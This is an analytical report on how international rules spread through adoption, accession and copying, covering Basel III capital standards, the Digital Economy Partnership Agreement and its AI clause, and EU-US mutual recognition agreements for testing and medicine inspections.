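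The rules were not final in early December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). According to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), the board was due to vote on 10 December.

American delay has affected other members. In January 2025 the British regulator postponed its version by a year, to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. Governments are reluctant to make their banks hold more capital than American competitors, so a delay in the largest market gives them a reason to wait. Jones and Zeitz also note that the EU and the United States now distrust each other's changes to Basel III and rely less on Basel compliance as proof that a foreign bank is well regulated.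 If so, non-members have less reason to adopt Basel III.

### The Committee's own figures

The final parts of Basel III were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. According to the Basel Committee, by the end of September 2025 around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions had put into effect the revised rules on credit risk and operational risk, as well as the output floor. Nearly 70% had put into effect the rules on credit risk in derivatives, and nearly 40% had done so for the rules on trading losses.

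Full implementation includes the trading rules, so the last of these figures means that no more than about ten of the 27 members can have had every standard in force almost three years after the deadline. The count of 27 also appears to include eight EU countries separately, although they share one law. When the EU applied most of the package in January 2025, it added eight jurisdictions to the count at once.

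In March 2026 the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of members had implemented the standards "or will shortly implement" them. The remaining members had told the Committee their plans. The figure therefore includes members that had not yet implemented the standards, and it does not show how closely each member's rules follow them. A jurisdiction counts as having a rule in force even if assessors later grade it poorly.

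### Successful soft law or shallow imitation

On a favourable reading, the Basel standards are a success for soft law. A committee from a dozen countries wrote a capital rule, and within 17 years more than 120 countries were applying it without a treaty or a vote. By late 2025 most members had put most of Basel III into force, and even a US administration that wanted to lower capital requirements chose to revise its Basel rules rather than abandon them.

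On the other reading, many countries adopted the standards mainly for appearance. They took the easy parts and left out much of the supervision and disclosure meant to make the capital figures trustworthy. Scholars who studied Basel I and other financial standards in East Asia called this "mock compliance", meaning that governments adopted the rules without enforcing them.

The first reading fits the evidence on Basel I better, and the second fits the evidence on its successors better. Basel I was short, and the IMF and the World Bank promoted it consistently. But the comparison is uneven, because the figure of 120 countries is a simple count of adopters, and by a similar count Basel II was also widely adopted.

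Partial adoption isn't necessarily a failure. A World Bank report found that some small or poor countries had adopted rules too complex for their financial systems. For them, taking three sensible components may have been better than taking all ten. Selective adoption does fail to create a common rule for all banks, but the number of components a country adopts is a poor measure of how safe its banks are.

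Critics also object that the countries that copied the standards had no say in them. Jones and Zeitz call these countries "standard-takers" and point out that the rules reflect the worries of the standard-setters. Basel III deals at length with complex trading, for example, but arguably neglects weaknesses that matter more in developing countries, such as banks setting aside too little money for bad loans. One of its liquidity rules could discourage long-term lending in countries where firms depend on banks for it.

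Defenders can reply that no country has to adopt the standards and that Basel II included a simplified option for developing countries, but this answers the complaint only if countries can refuse without much harm. A senior official at India's central bank said in 2015 that any deviation from global standards would hurt India's banks, both in reputation and in practice. India had a seat on the Committee by then, and a small country without one has even less room to deviate.

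More seats on the Committee may not have produced simpler rules. Brazil, China and India had already joined when it agreed Basel III, which is about twice as long as Basel II. But these new members were large economies with big banks, and their interests may have been closer to the founders' than to Madagascar's. The Committee consults some outsiders through a separate group, which has advised small economies to phase in one of the liquidity rules. This makes the rule easier to introduce but does not change its content.

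## How the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement spreads by accession and copying

A government needs the consent of every party to join the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), but it can copy DEPA's clauses into another treaty without permission, just as a bank regulator can adopt a Basel standard. Two countries have joined in the six years since the founders signed. Several other treaties contain similar clauses, although it is hard to show how much DEPA influenced them.

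Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, in *Overview of the DEPA*, calls it the world's first standalone digital trade agreement. Earlier digital trade rules were usually chapters in larger trade deals. DEPA covers areas including electronic invoices, privacy and AI, but does not cut tariffs on goods.

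### Which modules bind

The *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, has 16 modules. Ten set out what the parties should do on particular subjects, and the other six deal with matters such as disputes, exceptions and membership.

| Module | Firmest duty | What it only encourages |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Trade facilitation | Accept electronic trade documents as equal to paper | Linking customs systems across borders |
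| 3. Digital products | Charge no customs duties on electronic transmissions | Nothing further |
| 4. Data | Have a law protecting personal information | Recognising each other's privacy certificates |
| 5. Wider trust | None | Cooperation on cybersecurity and online safety |
| 6. Consumer trust | Outlaw online fraud and act against spam | Out-of-court settlement of consumer claims |
| 7. Digital identities | None | Making national identity systems work together |
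| 8. Emerging technologies | Promote cooperation between financial technology firms | Governance frameworks for AI |
| 9. Innovation | None | Data-sharing projects and open government data |
| 10. Small firms | Run a public website about the agreement | Helping small firms find partners abroad |
| 11. Digital inclusion | Cooperate, in ways the parties choose | Sharing experts and experience |

Even DEPA's firm duties leave room for national law, much as the WTO's e-commerce text does on customs forms and privacy. A country can meet the privacy duty with a law that makes companies keep their own voluntary promises.

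Four articles in the 2020 text had no legal force. They covered equal treatment of foreign digital products, encryption, cross-border data transfers and data localisation. In each, the parties affirm their existing "level of commitments" and then reproduce a clause in quotation marks. One annex states that these articles create no rights or obligations, and another excludes them from dispute settlement.

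The quoted clauses come from the trans-Pacific trade agreement, which all three founders had signed. The founders copied so literally that the data clause protects transfers by a "covered person", a term the trans-Pacific agreement defines but the 2020 version of DEPA did not. Oddly, the annexes also meant that a party could in principle take another to arbitration over the article on AI, which is very hard to breach, but not over a ban on sending data abroad.

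Affirming old commitments meant little to a country that had never made them, such as Korea, which is outside the trans-Pacific agreement. In July 2023 the founders signed the *Protocol to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, which New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade describes as reinforcing the "legal certainty and enforceability" of key rules for exporters and prospective members. Those rules are evidently the four articles, the only ones that the annexes had left without force. The protocol took effect in March 2024, about six weeks before Korea became a party.

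### What the AI article requires

In the first two of Article 8.2's four paragraphs, the parties recognise that AI is spreading and that governance frameworks for it matter, and acknowledge the benefits of aligning those frameworks internationally. In the third, they promise to "endeavour to promote the adoption" of frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. Under the fourth, when they adopt such frameworks, they must endeavour to consider internationally recognised principles, such as transparency and fairness.

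A government could probably satisfy DEPA's article on AI by publishing a voluntary code for companies and taking part in international discussions about AI ethics. It does not have to pass a law, appoint a regulator, test a model or report an accident. To win a case, another party would have to show that the government had not tried. But the article was unusual for its time, and New Zealand's ministry counts DEPA among the first trade agreements to cover AI.

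### How a country joins

The treaty and *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) Accession Process*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, together set out six steps for joining.

1. The applicant talks informally to all the parties.
2. It sends a formal request to New Zealand, which keeps the treaty's official documents and passes the request on.
3. The Joint Committee, in which every party has a seat, decides by consensus whether to begin, and sets up a working group with one party in the chair.
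4. The applicant shows the group how its laws meet DEPA's obligations, or what it will change so that they do. When Canada applied, Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, in *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement Joint Committee Commences Accession Work Group for Canada* (2022), explained that the group then reports to the Committee on the terms of entry.
5. The Committee approves the terms, again by consensus, and invites the applicant to join within a set period.
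6. The applicant ratifies and deposits a document accepting the terms. It becomes a party 60 days later, or once every existing party has finished its own legal procedures, whichever is later.

Any one party can therefore stop an application at the third or fifth step. It can also delay the last step by not finishing its paperwork. As of September 2026, eight economies had applied but not yet joined, according to the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's page *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*.

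| Applicant | Chair of its working group | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Singapore | Asked in 2021, party since May 2024 |
| Costa Rica | New Zealand | Asked in December 2022, invited in January 2025, party since September 2026 |
| Peru | Korea | Invited in January 2026, not yet a party in September |
| China | Chile | Asked in November 2021, still negotiating |
| Canada | New Zealand | Asked in May 2022, still negotiating |
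| United Arab Emirates | Singapore | Working group set up in June 2025 |
| El Salvador, Thailand, Ukraine, Uruguay | None yet | Have asked to join |

Korea, the first country to join DEPA by accession, later chaired the group that examined Peru. MLex's *Peru advances toward Digital Economy Partnership Agreement membership* (2026) reported the group's finding that Peru's existing laws, policies and practices showed it could comply. If newcomers meet the requirements without changing anything, accession mostly records agreement that already exists. More generally, DEPA's effect is hard to judge because the countries that apply are likely to be those whose laws are already close to its rules.

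Costa Rica waited about 25 months between asking to join DEPA and receiving an invitation, and another 20 before becoming a member. Much of the wait came after the negotiations had ended. By joining, Costa Rica probably also accepted the trans-Pacific data clause, though it later turned down the trans-Pacific agreement itself. Urías reports that there were warnings about a lack of studies before that refusal. DEPA was easier to accept because it required no tariff cuts that could threaten Costa Rican farmers.

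### Why China is still waiting

China applied to join the agreement on 1 November 2021, and the parties set up a working group on its accession the following August, according to Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry in *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement Joint Committee commences Accession Working Group for China* (2022). The two sides had held five ministerial meetings by November 2024, as China's central government reported in *China to advance efforts to join DEPA* (2024). The chief negotiators met again by video on 8 September 2026, according to a brief by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), so the application is still open after almost five years.

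China's commerce ministry presents membership as part of opening up its digital economy. *China's accession to DEPA broadens opening up in digital trade*, from China Services Info, quotes a spokesperson promising that China would prepare fully for substantive negotiations. The founders also have reasons to want China to join. Their treaty is open to any economy that meets its standards, and it would matter far more with a market that large. When Korea joined, the parties welcomed the "heft" that expansion would bring.

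The main objection to China's accession concerns data. *Working group launched on DEPA accession*, a 2022 briefing by China Policy, predicted that China's strict rules on data localisation would get in the way. Chinese law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and other important data in China, and to pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. In March 2024 China exempted many routine transfers, such as those for online shopping or hotel bookings, but it kept the basic system.

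When China applied, DEPA's clauses on data transfer and localisation created no obligations, so China could have accepted the text as it stood. The protocol has since made those clauses binding, and China would have to rely on exceptions. One allows restrictions that serve a legitimate public policy objective and go no further than the objective requires. Another lets a party take any measure that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security.

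A supporter of admitting China could argue that these exceptions exist to be used, and that China would still be bound by the rules on customs duties, electronic documents and consumer protection. An opponent could reply that if China joined with its localisation laws intact, every other party could keep similar laws on the same grounds. China would also gain a veto over later amendments and applicants, including Canada if China joined first, just as Canada would gain a veto over China's application if it joined first. The opponent has the better argument if DEPA's main purpose lies in its data clauses, but the case for admitting China is strong if the main purpose is to make paperwork compatible.

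China's long wait to join does not by itself show that anyone is blocking it. Canada applied only six months after China and is also still negotiating, although it already accepts the trans-Pacific data clause. In *Canada's possible accession to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, Global Affairs Canada said one reason to apply was that early members could help shape the agreement. If Canada joined now, it would be at least the sixth party.

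China also needs DEPA less than it did in 2021. Its upgraded trade agreement with the Southeast Asian countries, which covers the digital economy, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation* (Pitlo, 2026), a column for China's state news agency. China also supports the WTO's e-commerce agreement, which does not ban data localisation.

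### Do the modules travel on their own?

DEPA's supporters hoped it would spread even without new members. The Asian Trade Centre's *Unpacking the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)* described the modules as building blocks that governments could use in whole or in part, by putting them into other trade agreements or aligning their own policies with them. New Zealand's ministry says it has built on DEPA in its trade agreements with the United Kingdom and the EU.

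A state must accede to the whole Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, so individual modules can spread separately only if governments copy them. Governments have copied subjects and sentences from the modules and rewritten the rest.

Two passages in DEPA appear almost unchanged in later agreements, but they do not show that anyone copied from DEPA, because the trans-Pacific agreement contains both. One defines a cipher, roughly, as a mathematical method that uses a key to turn readable text into coded text. The UK government's *Chapter 15* (2022), the digital chapter of its agreement with New Zealand, has the same definition word for word. The other requires each party to run a free public website containing the text of the agreement and a summary. The *UK-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023), as the UK government published it, has the same requirement.

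Clauses on AI, digital identity and cross-border data are a better test, because the first two were new to trade agreements in 2020.

| Agreement | AI governance | Digital identity | Cross-border data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPA (2020) | Endeavour to promote frameworks | Endeavour to make systems work together | Duty to allow transfers, without force until the protocol |
| Singapore–Australia (2020) | Similar promise, plus cooperation on research and business use | Must pursue ways to make systems compatible | Binding, with a public policy exception |
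| Singapore–UK (2022) | Similar promises, extended to other new technologies | Promise to work towards compatible systems, with a separate memorandum | Binding, with a similar exception |
| Singapore–Korea (2022) | Similar promises | Promise to work towards compatible systems | Binding, with a similar exception |
| Singapore–EU (2025) | Mainly in a separate, non-binding partnership | Mainly in the same partnership | List of forbidden restrictions, with wide room for privacy law |
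| ASEAN (2026) | Among the subjects covered | Possible early project for businesses | Willing members may go ahead sector by sector |

Provisions on **AI governance** have spread without becoming stricter. Singapore and Australia used nearly the same phrase as DEPA about trusted, safe and responsible use, and added a duty to cooperate, for example by sharing research. The British and Korean agreements also rely on cooperation and best efforts. None of these agreements turns DEPA's promise to try into a duty to regulate.

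The rules on digital identity have become slightly firmer in one case. Under DEPA, each party must endeavour to promote systems that work together. Australia and Singapore must "pursue" mechanisms to make theirs compatible, which commits them to work towards compatibility but not to achieve it. Britain and Singapore signed a separate memorandum on digital identity. Such practical work may matter more than the wording of the agreements, since a company in London benefits only when a bank in Singapore can check its identity.

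Rules on **cross-border data** have the longest history. In their 2007 trade agreement, the United States and Korea promised only to "endeavor to refrain" from unnecessary barriers to data flows. The Trans-Pacific Partnership of 2016, the original version of the trans-Pacific agreement, required its members to allow transfers. DEPA's founders quoted that duty in 2020 without making it binding. Two months later, Singapore and Australia agreed a binding version, forbidding each other to "prohibit or restrict" transfers for business. Singapore then agreed binding rules with Britain and Korea.

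The EU replaced this approach with its own. Its agreement with Singapore lists restrictions that neither side may impose, such as requiring firms to use servers in its territory, and gives each side wide freedom to protect personal data. The EU also tied the text to its existing free trade agreement with Singapore, so that the two together count as a regional deal under WTO rules.

*The digital-only trade agreements*, a study by the National Board of Trade Sweden, compared DEPA with the Singapore–Australia agreement partly to find individual features that the EU could use in its own deals. The EU kept its own model, however, for the subject it cared about most.

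### The ASEAN agreement

The largest recent test is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed in Manila on 14 November 2026, after negotiations that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that it will take effect 180 days after signing, which would be in mid-May 2027, and will replace a 2019 e-commerce agreement.

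The agreement is legally binding and covers most of DEPA's subjects, including electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, also lists source code and financial technology. But Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that countries that are ready can start particular projects while others join later. For example, he said governments could open data transfers in some sectors, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security.

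The trans-Pacific countries made the clause a general duty, while ASEAN members can now approach it at different speeds. This is understandable in a group that ranges from Singapore to Laos, but it means that a company cannot tell from the list of signatories where it may send its data.

Singapore is the only ASEAN country in DEPA, though Thailand has applied. Singapore may well have brought DEPA's ideas to the talks, but it was not the only channel. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European companies in the region, proposed wording that included mutual recognition of privacy certificates and public policy exceptions for data transfers. Businesses that operate under several agreements have an interest in making them alike.

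Rules can also reach more states in a softer form. In November 2026 the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, which includes both China and the United States, issued a framework on digital trade (APEC, 2026). DEPA obliges each party to keep its law on electronic transactions consistent with one of two United Nations texts. Under the framework, APEC economies "are encouraged to" work towards aligning their laws with these or similar texts. DEPA bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, while APEC economies "support a moratorium" on them.

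### Studies of copied treaty text

Hand-picked examples can make copying look more common or more important than it is. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?*, Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig (2019) used text-analysis software to compare several hundred preferential trade agreements with earlier ones. They found that most of the agreements copied a sizeable majority of their content word for word from a single earlier one. At least a hundred took 80% or more of their text from one treaty, and many took 95% or more. The shares were even higher for some important chapters.

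Copying was most common among governments with few trained negotiators, which relied on existing texts because drafting is expensive, and among powerful states, which used their own templates to spread their preferred rules.

*Who Wrote the Rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?* (Allee and Andrew Lugg, 2016) compares the agreement's text with 74 earlier trade agreements that its members had signed. The ten closest matches were all agreements the United States had signed, and the investment chapter drew even more heavily on American wording. At least by this measure, the United States had more influence on the text than any other member.

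The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, and the other eleven countries kept most of the text, including the data clause. DEPA's founders copied the clause from that text in 2020. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting similar rules at the WTO. A clause can therefore keep spreading when its main sponsor no longer backs it, which is a mild form of lock-in.

*Evolution of digital trade law*, an article based on a dataset of digital trade clauses, traces governments' interest in templates written specifically for digital trade to the adoption of the revised trans-Pacific agreement in 2018. If so, DEPA is one of the agreements spreading an older model, as well as a source of new clauses.

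### What a match in wording can prove

Matching text is good evidence that drafters worked from an earlier document or shared a common source, but weaker evidence of whose document it was. Singapore is a party to all six agreements compared above, so they may show the influence of Singapore's negotiators rather than of DEPA. The Singapore–Australia agreement came only two months after DEPA, and the two sets of talks overlapped, so neither text is clearly the source of the other.

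Agreements without Singapore are better evidence of copying, but New Zealand's deals with the UK and the EU still involve a DEPA founder. The UK's 2023 digital trade agreement with Ukraine involves no founder and also provides for cooperation on digital identity. The UK had signed a similar clause with Singapore the year before, so the idea probably reached Ukraine through the UK. Ukraine has since applied to join DEPA.

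Matching text is also weak evidence of legal force. DEPA's duty to allow data transfers is a single sentence of 29 words. If a drafter changed "shall allow" to "shall endeavour to allow", 29 of the new sentence's 31 words (94%) would still match, but the duty would no longer be firm. In the original DEPA, the clause matched its source exactly but had no force because of an annex at the end of the treaty. Studies that measure shared words can easily miss both problems.

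Shared wording also cannot show that governments obey the rule, since these studies compare treaties, not national laws or what officials do. Accession has an advantage here because the working group examines an applicant's law before the applicant joins. When governments copy a clause into their own agreement, the parties that wrote it make no such check. In DEPA, the check happens only once. After that, each party reports on its own progress at Joint Committee meetings, and the others can take it to arbitration if they think it has broken a binding rule.

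## How mutual recognition agreements grow, stall and are repaired

Mutual recognition requires more lasting trust than DEPA's single check of an applicant's laws, because a regulator lets products onto its market based on tests or inspections done in another country. In return, neither country has to change its rules. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 such agreements but found that governments rarely report whether they work. The agreement between the EU and the United States, signed in 1998, is among the best documented, and most of it failed.

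### Trusting rules and trusting testers

Suppose Australia and New Zealand have different safety rules for electric kettles. If Australia recognises New Zealand's rules, a kettle that is legal in New Zealand can go on sale in Australia without meeting the Australian rules. The Australian regulator has to trust that New Zealand's rules protect people about as well as its own and that New Zealand enforces them.

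If Australia recognises New Zealand's conformity assessments but not its product rules, the kettle must still meet the Australian rule, though a laboratory in New Zealand can test it. The Australian regulator then has to trust the laboratory's skill, its knowledge of Australian rules, and the New Zealand authority that selects and supervises it.

Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two places where governments recognise each other's rules for goods in general: the EU's internal market, and Australia and New Zealand. The EU has a Commission and a court to police the system. Australia and New Zealand have similar incomes and similar expectations about safety, but they still made their exceptions for medicines, road vehicles and gas appliances permanent in 2010.

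A government gives up less control by recognising another state's conformity assessments than by recognising its rules, but firms also save less. An exporter avoids a second round of tests but still has to design products to meet two sets of rules, and Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute most of the cost of technical barriers to the differences between rules.

A regulator that relies on another country's inspection of a medicine factory has to trust both the inspectors and the rules they apply. The inspectors are usually government officials who check the factory against their own country's manufacturing rules.

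### The agreement of 1998

In the late 1980s the EU was removing regulatory barriers inside its own market, and American companies feared losing ground there. Business leaders on both sides of the Atlantic campaigned for "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". After four years of negotiation, the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement with six annexes in London in May 1998.

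The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* lets each side keep its own standards. For most products, each side proposes laboratories on its own territory that it considers competent to test against the other side's rules. The other side has 60 days to confirm or oppose each laboratory, and must accept results from those it confirms. Regulators can still ban or recall any product they find dangerous. A side that loses market access because the other has not met its obligations may suspend an annex.

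| Annex | Trial period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never operated; the EU suspended it in 2003 |
| Recreational craft | 18 months | Operated from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Medical devices | 3 years, then 2 more | Never operated; defunct since 2003 |
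| Inspections of medicine factories | 3 years | Never fully operated until the two sides replaced it in 2017 |

The annexes on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns the interference devices cause one another, were the easiest to carry out. Manufacturers sold the same equipment around the world, and regulators increasingly relied on international standards. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 laboratories for telecommunications and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility.

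But these annexes soon mattered less. In 1998 the EU began letting manufacturers of telecommunications equipment declare for themselves that a product met the rules, and in 2004 it did the same for electromagnetic compatibility. American exporters then had little need for an approved laboratory. The two annexes also covered only about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had hoped to include.

The annex on recreational craft mattered mainly to American boat builders, because the EU required independent certification while the US Coast Guard let builders certify their own boats. Few builders used it. Many had long relationships with European certifiers and kept subcontracting the work to them. The annex covered only safety, and it stopped operating in 2006 after the EU added limits on noise and exhaust emissions to its rules.

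### Why the electrical annex failed

The EU lets manufacturers declare that most ordinary electrical goods are safe, and officials check products once they are on sale. American exporters therefore already had easy access to the EU. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires that an independent laboratory it has approved certify most electrical equipment used at work. The annex was supposed to give European exporters comparable access by having OSHA accept European laboratories.

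Under the annex, OSHA was to rely on European authorities to inspect those laboratories. But it insisted on visiting them itself, and in October 2000 it began asking for a fee. Fifteen EU countries had sent in applications, largely in languages other than English, and OSHA rejected a number of them for that reason or because they were incomplete. Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that a joint committee on the annex could have solved such problems if the two sides had cooperated.

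The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) suspended the EU's obligations under the annex "in whole", citing American procedures for recognising laboratories and OSHA's failure to rely on European inspections. This contradicts Correia de Brito and colleagues, who write that neither side ever suspended the annex.

The EU had the better case on the text of the annex. It later went further and asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations of conformity, but here OSHA had the stronger argument under American law. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) explained why it refused. By law, OSHA's safety standards must provide a "high degree of worker protection", and the agency found no good evidence that self-declaration would do so. Such a system would also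 need the power to recall or ban unsafe products, which OSHA appeared to lack.

OSHA estimated that checking products on the market would cost it about $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its laboratory programme. The estimate is rough, but even a tenth of it would have been a large new expense for an agency with a budget of $558 million.

Nobody has repaired the annex. Orgalim (2023), a federation of Europe's technology industries, was still asking for a replacement, a new annex on machinery that would make European laboratories eligible for OSHA's recognition. At the time, OSHA required 37 categories of product to carry marks from laboratories it had approved.

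### Why regulators did not carry out the health annexes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both medical devices and medicines. For devices, the agreement let European bodies review certain low-risk and medium-risk products against American rules, but the FDA kept the final decision. The two sides disagreed about how to classify risks and how much caution was justified. They extended the trial period by two years and then gave up.

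The annex on medicine factories depended on the FDA deciding, country by country, that European inspectors and the laws behind them were equivalent to its own. The FDA acknowledged in *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998) that it had no extra money in its budget for this work.

In *FDA Confronts Mutual Recognition Reality*, Dickinson (1997) reported an official estimate that the assessments would occupy up to 50 full-time staff, in a field organisation that had 1,100 investigators and already faced cuts. He also wrote that FDA enforcement staff disliked the agreement because they thought its wording was too loose.

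The FDA wanted European officials to join it in training and inspections before it recognised them, but the two sides never finished this work. Ten more countries joined the EU in 2004, so there were more inspectorates to assess.

The number of countries cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada had its own agreement with the EU and evaluated all fifteen national systems in a shorter trial period. US trade officials had wanted the American agreement, but the FDA had to do the work, and a memorandum with the US Trade Representative let the FDA make every decision within its authority.

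The European Commission reviewed its mutual recognition agreements in 2004. It noted that political agreements could not guarantee results that depended on an independent agency, and decided to seek no more agreements of this type with the United States. It preferred agreements in which the two sides align their rules first. The EU and the United States had just concluded one covering 49 types of marine equipment, which was relatively easy because both already followed International Maritime Organization rules.

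### How the medicines annex came back

The FDA returned to the medicines annex after it found an easier way to judge European inspectors. The EU already regularly audited its members' national inspectorates, and in 2014 the FDA began sending teams to observe the audits. By the end of 2016 it had observed 12, five of them in Eastern Europe, and planned to observe 12 more in 2017, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017). GMP, or good manufacturing practice, is the set of rules for making medicines safely and consistently.

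The EU also assessed the FDA, a much smaller job. The European Commission had one agency to examine, while the FDA had 28 countries.

The two sides announced a new annex in March 2017, and it took effect that November. It differed from the 1998 version in how it dealt with incomplete assessments:

1. The annex could start once the FDA had assessed eight EU countries.
2. The FDA then added countries as it finished assessing them.
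3. It had until 15 July 2019 to assess the rest. If it missed the date, the agreement could end, although the two sides could extend the deadline for countries that had sent in their documents late.

The first eight member states the FDA recognised included Malta and Croatia but not Germany. *MRA*, a notice for medicine manufacturers, explained that the list reflected the order of the assessments and did not mean that other countries had failed. The deadline protected the EU against a permanent division between members whose inspections counted and those whose inspections did not. By late June 2019 only Slovakia was still waiting for recognition, as RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact* reported. The FDA recognised it on 11 July, four days before the deadline.

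The two sides also had to agree on how to handle confidential information. In 1997 the EU worried that the FDA would publish European inspection reports under American freedom of information law. Twenty years later the EU complained that the FDA was removing trade secrets from the reports it shared. In August 2017 the two sides signed an arrangement that let them exchange full reports.

Since July 2019, importers have not had to retest in the EU each batch of most medicines made and tested in the United States. A qualified person in the EU must still certify each batch, according to *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019), a notice from Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency.

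The European Medicines Agency's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)* describes the annex's current scope. The annex has covered veterinary medicines since May 2023, and they have also been exempt from batch testing in the EU since 29 May 2026. It still excludes human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. The two sides were originally due to decide on these by July 2022, but they postponed the decision because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They have not set a new date, but they have agreed to start technical cooperation on the subject.

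The repair probably succeeded because the regulators themselves benefited from it. An inspector who does not have to visit a well-run factory in France can visit a riskier one elsewhere, and the FDA had wanted to redirect its inspectors this way since the 1990s. OSHA would have gained little from accepting European laboratories, since its own programme was cheap to run.

### Forty-five agreements or one scheme

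The EU–US agreement connects only two partners. If ten regulators wanted to recognise one another through bilateral agreements, they would need one for each pair, or 45 in total. Under a shared scheme, each would join once. Adding an eleventh regulator would take ten more bilateral agreements, or one accession to the shared scheme.

| Regulators | Bilateral agreements | Accessions to one scheme |
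|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 25 | 300 | 25 |
| 45 | 990 | 45 |

Bilateral agreements do not automatically combine into a larger one. Under Article 19 of the agreement between the EU and the United States, neither has any obligation under the other's agreements with third countries unless they agree otherwise in writing. The United States therefore does not have to accept Australian inspections just because the EU does.

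The scope of the agreements also varies. The EU has arrangements on medicine factories with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. The arrangement with Japan leaves out veterinary medicines, while those with Canada and New Zealand leave out active ingredients. Connecting the EU and these seven countries to one another would take 28 bilateral agreements.

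A shared scheme saves less work than the table suggests if every member checks every other. Ten regulators that each examine the other nine carry out 90 assessments. If they all accept the findings of one joint team, they need only ten assessments, but each member must then rely on foreign testers it has never examined.

### Three shared schemes

Three international schemes have grown well beyond their founders, although they do not all recognise the same thing.

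| Scheme | Founders | Present size | Entry test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Acceptance of Data, for chemical testing | The 24 OECD countries, 1981 | 38 OECD countries and seven others | Outsiders show that they monitor their laboratories properly |
| International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), for medicines | Regulators and industry groups from the EU, Japan and the United States, 1990 | 25 members and 43 observers | Regulators apply at least three basic guidelines and take part in meetings |
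| Common Criteria arrangement, for computer security | Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, 1998 | About thirty countries | Countries that want to issue certificates let members' experts follow a trial certification |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, created Mutual Acceptance of Data so that a company would not have to repeat the same safety test in every country where it sold a chemical. For its data to be accepted, a laboratory must use the OECD's test guidelines and follow the principles of good laboratory practice, which govern how it plans, records and stores its work (OECD, *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report*, 2021).

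American regulators had written the first rules of this kind in the 1970s, after they found that Industrial Bio-Test, a large testing company, had fabricated results. In 1989 the OECD added a framework under which each government monitors its own laboratories and the others rely on its checks.

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join its Mutual Acceptance of Data system since 1997, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have done so. The OECD estimates that the system saves about €309 million a year.

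The main weakness is uneven coverage. According to the OECD, a country has to accept data on a product only if its own monitoring programme covers that type of product, and Argentina takes part fully only for some types. The scheme also leaves the hardest question, whether a chemical is safe enough to sell, to national regulators, who must accept the data but can draw different conclusions from it.

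The International Council for Harmonisation writes common guidelines on the evidence that drug companies submit. A company can therefore use much of the same evidence everywhere, but it still needs permission from each regulator because the council's members do not recognise one another's approvals.

The ICH began in 1990 and was reformed as a Swiss legal entity in October 2015, according to *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)* from IFPMA, the international association of drug manufacturers. The reform opened membership to regulators around the world, and Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) puts membership at 25 as of June, when Pakistan and New Zealand had just become observers. Several members are industry associations, so fewer than 25 are regulators.

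SBE News (2025) reports that applicants must apply three guidelines, which cover drug stability, making active ingredients and running clinical trials. There are several dozen guidelines in all, so a new member may have adopted only a small part of them, as many countries did with Basel II.

As the ICH grew, membership became a less reliable sign that a regulator could be trusted. The World Health Organization had used membership to identify "stringent regulatory authorities", whose judgements other countries could rely on. As more regulators joined, the WHO proposed changing that definition, according to Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*. Entry requirements that are adequate for a body that writes guidelines may be too weak for deciding whose drug approvals to accept.

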